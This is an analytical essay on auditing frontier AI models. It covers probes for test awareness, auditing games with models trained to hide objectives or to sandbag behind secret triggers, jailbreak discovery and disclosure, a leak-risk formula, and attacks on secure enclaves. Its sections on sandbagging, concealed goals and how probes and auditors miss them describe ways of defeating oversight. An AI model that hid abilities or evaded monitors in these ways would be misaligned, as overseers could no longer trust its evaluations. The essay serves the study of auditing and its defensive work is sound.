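Other research gives reasons for caution. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. For each model they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell test questions from real users' messages. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

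$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a positive case} > \text{score of a negative case})$$

Each model's probe, at its best layer, scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from others, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign in the text that the model was aware of being tested. The prompts the probe rated most test-like were hardly more likely than others to make the model mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model.

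The models may have recognised the tests without mentioning it in their output, or the probes may have detected something else, such as the difference in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. For four of the six models, the probe was no better than a random direction in the model's activations at predicting the model's output.

To settle such questions, researchers need to already know when a model thinks it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then tried ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

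Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting, which makes the failure more worrying. But their model mostly recognised exam questions. It added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on one multiple-choice exam, and to 5% or fewer of its answers on several safety tests. The methods might do better on the high-stakes scenarios that safety auditors care about most.

Auditors can also ask a model whether an interaction was a test, which requires only query access. Donnelly and colleagues report that when UK AISI asked two Claude models this after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Over the same interactions, the share in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Anyone who looked only at the unprompted remarks would have thought that evaluation awareness was declining. However,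 the answers can't show whether the model had noticed the test at the time or worked it out when asked.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds models with hidden faults and another team tries to find them. Because the organisers know the right answers, they can measure how well each kind of access works.

In the best-known auditing game, run in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the three teams' success to their access to the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send queries to the model.

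This result is weak evidence for white-box audits, though people often cite it in their favour. Only one team was limited to querying the model, and another team might have done better with the same access. The winners also had the training data, which is not part of the model, so the result can't show how much the weights helped.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that UK AISI ran. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, and the auditors had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives.

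In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, but they couldn't train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. It had 70 billion weights, but its makers had trained it to imitate the answers of a model with eight billion, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

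A probe for deception, which requires internal access, gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. The scores were right, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act because probes also reacted to double negatives in other models.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the auditors increased their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one harmless model. But they dropped their correct suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagger, and classified only two of the five models correctly, where random guessing would typically get two or three right.

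The auditors might have caught Oak with more time. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the auditors had not fine-tuned it on one by the end of the game. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning on one example therefore brought out the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. The method was less reliable for proving that a model was sandbagging, because it also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by ten points.

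Training the models not to refuse requests did not help expose the sandbagging models. This suggests that a helpful-only version would not have exposed them either, because a sandbagging model gives a wrong answer rather than refusing.

Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging set off by a trained-in trigger may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that results from a model's own reasoning. They also couldn't estimate how often each method would work, because they had only one team of auditors and so few models.

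### When black-box tools win

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as auditors, which let them run far more games. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

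Every agent could chat with the model. The table shows how often agents succeeded with chat alone and with some of the added tools.

| Tool | Uses activations? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
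| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote varied inputs, ran them all and passed the results to the agent. Without it, the last three tools were no better than chat alone.

White-box tools helped with some models. Among those that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with white-box tools. Among models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

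In one case, a white-box tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts revealed ideas about AI regulation and criticism of government. The agent used this clue to find the model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the tools with a helper model found it 15 times.

These results depend partly on the agent's skill. Haiku 4.5 often ignored useful tools, and it followed false leads when the honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have. A stronger agent, or a person who knows the methods, might learn more from activations. The best tools count as black-box because they don't show the auditor the model's internals, but they need more control over the conversation than many public chatbots allow.

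Internal access is most useful when a model's fault leaves no trace in its output. The UK game and *AuditBench* seem to disagree about prompting because the models they tested had different hidden faults. A model that opposes AI regulation will show it in some of its answers, so an auditor who sends enough varied prompts has a good chance of seeing it. Cedar's answers looked like those of a weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in them.

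### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditors who can't get more access may be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far this works by training small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the model each auditor saw, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the auditor was. Access began with the model's output, then added logits or log-probabilities, then activations one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output.

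| Audit task | Models audited | What more access added | What more data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger auditors |
| Detecting swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Gains up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detecting lies | Four open-weight language models | The first visible layer added 0.13 to AUROC | 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them |

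The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{average prediction for group 1} - \text{average prediction for group 2}\,\right|$$

The auditor can compute this formula from outputs alone, so they mainly need more outputs. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the auditor splits $n$ queries evenly between the groups, the standard error of the difference is $0.6/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.3 with 4 queries and 0.06 with 100. Looking at activations does little to reduce this sampling error.

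In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while looking plausible. An auditor who saw only predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Seeing the logit helped, as did seeing activations from the layers nearest the output and the input. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps details that later layers lose, which makes a response to the wrong input easier to spot.

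This is the strongest result in favour of internal access, but the classifiers took only five numbers as input and were tiny compared with a chatbot. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test access to weights or gradients. An auditor who could run the true weights wouldn't need a detector for this kind of cheating, because they could repeat the query and compare the answers.

The lie detection experiments used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The auditors were trained on statements that the models had either answered truthfully or lied about on instruction. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer of activations closest to the output. With 3,000 transcripts, the auditors scored 0.90 on average without activations and 0.98 with that layer. With the layer and only 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

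The benefit varied by model. With only the text of the replies, auditors scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma would underestimate how much auditors of Mistral need it.

The auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, such as a model denying it knew something because the user had said they meant harm. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the score was no better than guessing, and more access made the results worse. The auditors may have learned to spot the traces of an instruction to lie, which wouldn't be present in a model that lies for other reasons. The high scores are therefore a poor guide to how well an auditor would catch a commercial model deceiving its users.

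### Which questions need which access

The table sets out the least access that the evidence supports for each kind of audit question.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups of people differently? | Many ordinary queries |
| Does it have unwanted habits or loyalties? | Queries, with control over how the conversation and answer begin |
| What harmful help could it give if it stopped refusing? | Queries to a version without refusal training |
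| Does it behave better when it says it is being tested? | Raw reasoning, and the ability to edit it |
| Has it recognised a test without saying so? | Activations, and the ability to change them to see whether it matters |
| Is it lying? | Activations from one layer, or log-probabilities if those aren't available |
| Has the developer swapped its answers? | Logits and activations, or a way to rerun the true model |
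| Is it hiding an ability, or did training only suppress it? | Fine-tuning |
| What is the worst that an input could make it do? | Gradients, alongside black-box attacks |

Only the last two rows depend on gradients or on changing the weights. De facto white-box access is enough even for those, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model.

The case for fine-tuning is stronger than that for gradient searches. In direct tests, fine-tuning has exposed hidden abilities that prompting failed to reveal. No study here shows a gradient search finding a serious fault in a leading chatbot that good black-box attacks had missed. Such searches may matter more for models that accept images and for safety filters.

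Cen and Alur also argue that simple queries produce evidence that is harder to dispute. If a system gives a discriminatory answer, nobody can deny that the system produced it, whereas a company can argue about what a pattern of activations means. The UK game supports this point, since even the auditors didn't believe their probe's correct result. Black-box tests also keep working when a company changes how it builds its models, and they are cheap enough to repeat often. But Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

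One proposal is to treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the model is fair, decides how often the test may wrongly overturn it, and works out what evidence is needed to stay within that error rate. The company would then have to grant whatever access is needed to gather that evidence. By that standard, a company could reasonably refuse to give activations to someone auditing a model for fairness, but it would struggle to justify refusing fine-tuning to someone checking whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

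## Are weaknesses found in audits fixed before attackers find them?

An audit lowers the risk of attack if the auditor finds a weakness that attackers would otherwise have found, and the company fixes it first. It can raise the risk if the company can't or doesn't fix the weakness and the finding leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed many of the weaknesses that outside testers reported to them, in one case within a day, but they haven't said how many they left unfixed.

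### What government testers found

The best-documented cases come from the two companies' work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, which both companies described on September 12, 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that other protections would keep attackers from exploiting the flaws. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It probably helped that part of the attack relied on ordinary software bugs, since fixing one step is often enough to stop an attack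 that needs several.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by training its classifiers further. OpenAI didn't say how long these repairs took.

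Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers. The testers fooled early versions with hidden instructions, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of attack. The testers produced another universal jailbreak with an automated system, and Anthropic said only that it was using this one to improve its safeguards.

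Both companies had an interest in presenting this work as a success, but the testers broadly agree that it was one. UK AISI reports that dozens of vulnerabilities were found with the two companies in 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, though it refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. According to OpenAI, UK AISI also thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger, to the point that an ordinary user developing a universal attack would probably be banned.

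The arrangement may not last. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that UK AISI would not get to test either company's new models.

### Did the testers need gradients or weights?

OpenAI gave UK AISI models without some of their guardrails, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected safeguards and account bans during testing. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models, details of how its safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Neither company mentions giving anyone gradients, activations or weights, so the testers apparently worked without them.

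This was grey-box access at most, so these repairs are good evidence for the value of deep access, but not of white-box access in particular. They also don't show that gradients would have been useless. UK AISI had previously wanted more access than this. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, lists the ability to fine-tune models among the things evaluators need.

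Anthropic found that deeper access helped testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and that the classifier scores helped them refine their attacks. This is in tension with the advice of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, that companies should give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Withholding information reduces what can leak, but it also means assessors miss more weaknesses that someone else could find.

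OpenAI makes a similar point about UK AISI's access, and adds that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to encounter without it. The access made testing more efficient, and it may also have led OpenAI to fix some weaknesses that attackers would never have found.

### Weaknesses that resist repair

UK AISI's boundary point jailbreaking, the attack that beat both companies' filters using only yes-or-no answers, is harder to fix than a single jailbreak because it is a method that can generate new jailbreaks after a company blocks one. UK AISI told both companies about it before publication, and both developed specific countermeasures. But UK AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

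In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that jailbreaks from this method still got past Anthropic's latest deployed biology classifier at least 92% of the time. The test covered only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed someone developing such an attack on the public service.

Testers can also miss weaknesses. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the government restricted the model because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

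According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company repaired the weakness by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted its restrictions on June 30. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic argues that the weakness was minor because many less capable models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If Anthropic is right, the weakness that the testers missed gave attackers almost nothing new.

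People in the field disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a repair. A company can often block a known technique within weeks, but it is much harder to remove the underlying weakness so that variations fail too.

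### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Fixing a weakness prevents an attack only if attackers would have found it. Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers find the same jailbreaks as auditors, but security researchers have studied the same question for software flaws. They wanted to know whether governments should report the flaws they discover or keep them secret for spying. Secrecy is riskier if an enemy is likely to find the same flaw.

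Two studies from 2017 reached quite different estimates of how often different people find the same software flaw. RAND, a US research organisation, studied a private collection of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. CyberScoop reports that other people had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Herr, Schneier and Morris found a much higher rate. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives 15% to 20% within a year for their whole dataset, and 20% within just 90 days for the Android operating system.

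The RAND figures are probably too low for judging the risk of attack. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the rate as the share of flaws that someone else independently discovers and discloses, so it leaves out any flaw that a criminal also found but kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that the collection of flaws was small and may not have been typical.

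These rates are hard to apply to neural networks. Researchers can usually tell whether two people have found the same software bug, because the bug has a place in the code. Two jailbreaks with no words in common may exploit the same weakness in a model's training, and nobody can point to a faulty line to confirm it. Two people will almost never independently find the same jailbreak if that means the same wording, but they may often do so if it means the same general trick.

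A programmer can correct a software bug without affecting much else, while a new filter or more training can change how an AI system responds to thousands of unrelated requests, as Fable 5's users found. But AI companies run their closed models on their own servers, so a repair reaches every user at once, whereas ordinary software stays vulnerable on each computer until someone installs the update.

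### When does an audit lower the risk?

A simple calculation combines the chances of discovery, repair and leakage. For a weakness that an auditor finds, let $r$ be the chance that attackers would find it unaided, $f$ the chance that the company fixes it, and $l$ the chance that the finding leaks if the company doesn't fix it. Assume that fixes are complete, nothing leaks before a fix, and leaks are independent of attackers' own discoveries.

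Without the audit, the chance that attackers get the weakness is $r$. With the audit, they can get it only if the company fails to fix it, and then either by finding it themselves or through a leak:

$$(1-f)\,\bigl[r + (1-r)\,l\bigr]$$

This is smaller than $r$, so the audit lowers the risk, when

$$l < \frac{rf}{(1-f)(1-r)}$$

The inputs in this table are invented, to illustrate how much the limit can vary.

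| Chance that attackers find it ($r$) | Chance of a fix ($f$) | The audit lowers risk if the chance of a leak ($l$) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 64% |
| 30% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 60% | 3.1% |

In the first case, an auditor would do more harm than good only by being extremely careless. In the other two, a 4% chance of a leak would be enough for the audit to raise the risk. If $r$ and $f$ add up to more than 100%, the audit lowers the risk even if every unfixed finding leaks.

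The software studies show that the limit depends heavily on $r$. With a 60% chance of a fix, the limit is about 9% at RAND's one-year rate of 5.7% and about 38% at a rate of 20%.

Audits therefore give the least protection against weaknesses that outsiders would rarely find or that developers can't fix. This matters for white-box audits because auditors ask for internal access to find what others would miss. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding a weakness, the company has a 60% chance of fixing it, and an unfixed finding has a 10% chance of leaking. The audit then raises the chance that attackers get the weakness from 2% to 4.7%.

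Looking for rare or unfixable weaknesses still has benefits that the formula leaves out. Attackers' tools improve, so a weakness that almost nobody could find this year may be easy to find next year. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, and attackers can use such products too. A company that knows about a weakness it can't fix can also delay the release, restrict who may use the model or monitor it more closely.

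In other respects, it makes audits look better than they are, because few fixes are complete and a finding can leak before the company finishes the repair. There is little time for a leak if the repair takes a day, but a redesign may take months.

The formula also treats each weakness separately, although an attacker needs only one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a study by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers have a 3% chance of finding each jailbreak. If a model has 12 jailbreaks and the company repairs 10, the chance that attackers find at least one drops from 31% to 6%. If the model has 200 and the company repairs 10, the chance stays above 99%. Repairing individual findings barely lowers the risk for a model that weak, so the company needs repairs that remove whole classes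 of attack, like Anthropic's redesign.

Leading models differ widely in how hard their safeguards are to break. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tested four of them under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixing a single weakness probably helps more in models like the last two, where attackers have fewer other weaknesses to exploit.

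### When to publish, and who decides

Auditors also release findings on purpose. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, for publishing it. The deadline pushes the maker to act. Waiting is risky because other people may find the flaw too. Estimates from the two software studies of the chance of that happening within 90 days range from under 1% to 20%.

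A fixed deadline suits jailbreaks less well, because the company may not have a good fix by then. UK AISI instead limited what it published about boundary point jailbreaking. It explained the general idea and reported its results, but withheld parts of the algorithm, the code and the working attacks. Other companies could learn that their filters might be vulnerable, while an attacker would still have to do much of the work of developing an attack.

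The developer usually decides what an outside researcher may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete process for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay researchers for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed. Both companies grade the severity of reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see.

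Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any reporting programmes they have. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. Smaller companies are often no better prepared. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked at 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

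Anthropic has been more open about cyber jailbreaks. Since the Fable 5 suspension, anyone has been able to report one for that model without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They can also tell other affected companies, which matters because a jailbreak that works on one model sometimes works on others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited period. Software has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. A clearinghouse would take decisions about disclosure away from companies that may prefer to keep embarrassing findings quiet. But it would hold details of many developers' unfixed weaknesses in one place, as an auditor with several clients does.

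Whoever decides needs a way to judge how serious a finding is. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last measure, a technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. An auditor's most original findings would often score zero, even though a leak of those findings would make the most difference. But the draft lets assessors raise the overall rating when a fix is unlikely soon.

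Government testers also have to decide whether to tell the developer what they find, because a finding may matter for national security. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI said it was still working out how to disclose such findings to developers. If a government kept a weakness secret from the developer, the developer wouldn't know to fix it, and the audit would add to the risk of a leak without preventing any attack. There is no sign that CAISI or UK AISI has done this. In the Fable 5 case, though, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

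## Which technical designs limit the added risk?

Before an audit starts, a company can make a leak less likely by controlling what the auditor may run, where it runs and what data may leave. An audit can help attackers if the auditor misuses the access, if an intruder steals the auditor's login, if someone gets hold of the weights, or if the findings leak. Existing designs protect the weights much better than they protect the findings, which remain poorly protected.

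### Research interfaces

With a research interface, the auditor sends a request to the company's servers, for example to record one layer's activations on a set of prompts. The servers run the analysis and return the result, and the weights stay on the servers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a proposal by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, for an interface with four kinds of analysis. Auditors could record activations, change them, and compute gradients with respect to the input. They could also see which "experts" handle each token. Experts are sub-networks found in many large models, which send each token through only a few of them.

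Auditors often don't need to see the raw activations or gradients. To test whether a model keeps track of a user's politics, for example, an auditor can send 2,000 labelled conversations to the servers, which record the activations, train a classifier on half of them and report its accuracy on the other half. Fine-tuning can work similarly. The auditor supplies the examples, the servers train a temporary copy of the model, and the auditor sends prompts to the copy. The servers compute gradients at every training step but don't have to send them to anyone outside.

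A company can also give auditors a coarser version of a signal. In a model with a width of 16,384, the gradient for one input token is a list of 16,384 numbers, and a gradient attack uses the whole list to rank possible replacements for that token. An auditor who wants to know which tokens drove a decision needs only one number per token. An attacker could use those numbers to find the tokens that matter, but not to choose replacements for them.

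An interface keeps the weights safe as long as it doesn't return signals that someone could use to rebuild them. It also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen login. Hurel and colleagues recommend restricting each connection to the evaluation's task, recording sessions, reviewing query patterns and making logins expire automatically. These measures do less to stop a dishonest auditor, who can still request harmful help from a model that won't refuse, until someone reads the logs. They do even less to protect findings, because the auditor still reads the model's answers.

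### Mock models

A stricter design gives the auditor no direct access to the real model. The company provides a mock model, which accepts the same commands but has different weights. The auditor writes and debugs the tests on the mock, then submits the code. The company reads the code, runs it on the real model and returns the results.

The nonprofit OpenMined has built software called PySyft for this kind of work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to work with. The researchers wrote code to check whether the platform's algorithm disproportionately promoted highly suggestive videos, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before letting it run. The results showed that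 the algorithm did not. Because the researchers never saw the real data, the trial didn't need an extensive legal review.

Language models are harder to imitate than tables of data. An auditor can use a mock with random weights to check whether their code runs, but not whether a probe for deception works, because the mock has learned nothing. An open-weight model is a better stand-in for testing the probe, but the best layer to examine may differ in the real model, so the auditor may have to submit code that tests every layer.

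This design does the most to stop misuse. An intruder on the auditor's laptop finds only the mock and the test code, and a dishonest auditor has to get a harmful request past a reviewer. Neither can copy the weights, because the auditor has no direct access to them.

When every job needs approval, the auditor can't quickly follow a hunch. If each approval takes two working days, an audit of 20 working days allows at most ten rounds of tests. The delay affects automated searches much less. A gradient attack with 500 steps can run as one approved job, because the program itself chooses each step from the result of the previous one.

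### How a secure enclave works

When a company runs an auditor's code itself, it sees the tests, and the auditor has to trust that it ran them on the right model. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can deal with both problems. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts what it is working on and can prove which software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

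1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who inspects the memory should see only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
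3. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints.
4. The company and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. They also check that the report includes a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
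5. If everything matches, the company sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the tests, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved and releases the results, and then its operator shuts it down.

The fourth step works only if both sides know which software each fingerprint belongs to. If the software is open source and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compute the fingerprint, so one honest person who gets a different result can expose a swap.

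The enclave's software also has to be secure. If it includes a remote login service, an administrator can sign in and change the code after the chip has issued its report. The designers therefore remove remote logins and restrict the messages that programs can send out. Anthropic adds, in a paper on running models this way, that the hardware disables debugging tools and stops even the operating system from reading the enclave's memory.

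Companies may not want to show an auditor all the code that runs their model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of those operations can send data out, so the hidden code can't either.

An enclave enforces whatever rules both sides approve. If they approve code that exports every activation, the enclave will run it. A company that wants to limit what an auditor learns still has to restrict which analyses the auditor can run, just as it would with an ordinary interface.

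### Whom does the enclave protect?

Enclaves can protect the weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Only protecting the weights reduces the risk of attack. When the audit runs on the company's own servers, a research interface can protect the weights without an enclave. An enclave is more useful when the weights have to go to a machine someone else owns.

Hiding the tests from the company can even increase the risk. Without logs of an auditor's prompts, the company can't notice if the auditor asks for help with a weapon, and it can't repair a weakness unless the auditor reports it. The secrecy is meant to stop companies from training their models on the test questions. A compromise would be to hide the prompts during the test and give the company the successful attacks afterwards.

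### The attacks of 2025

Both sides have to trust the chip maker. It holds the keys used to certify each chip, and the lowest layers of software are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues are too optimistic about the enclave's guarantees, as research published a year earlier shows. They argue that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break those guarantees, and that a provider who physically inspected the memory could not read the data.

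In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the enclaves that Intel and AMD build into server processors. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and the motherboard. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the device only reads the encrypted memory, and the attacker matches the encrypted values to predictable pieces of data. The equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

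Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* works on the newer DDR5, and therefore against the latest enclaves, as SecurityWeek explains.

The researchers extracted signing keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report that a program is running in an enclave when it is running outside one. The researchers showed that this also defeats the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor's enclave. A company that accepted the false report would send its weights to the attacker. If the company accepts reports from any genuine chip, one compromised machine anywhere could be enough to expose the weights, so it should accept reports only from specific machines whose location it knows.

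Intel says that such physical attacks remain outside what its enclaves promise to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. Weeks before *TEE.fail* appeared, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), considered enclaves a useful extra layer of defence, but not enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks.

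For an audit, the danger depends on who has physical access to the server. If the enclave is in the company's own data centre, those people work for an organisation that already has the weights. They could use the attack to read the auditor's tests, or to fake a report and run a different model from the one they promised. Either would ruin the audit without helping anyone steal the model. If the enclave is in a rented data centre or on the auditor's premises, a bribed technician might be able to take the weights. The enclave alone is therefore a poor reason to send weights to a site the company wouldn't otherwise trust.

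### What the pilots have shown

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first trial between an AI company and a government tester, which used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic supplied the model, GPT-2, and UK AISI supplied biology questions from a public dataset. Trask and colleagues say the trial ran five rows of the dataset. The evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. Because anyone can download GPT-2 and the dataset was public, the trial tested the procedure but not whether the enclave could protect secrets.

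On August 27, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

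The auditors in the trial sent prompts and read answers, as they could have done through the public service, so it wasn't a white-box audit. The enclave mainly served to hide the prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues show that the test was possible, but they don't publish any scores.

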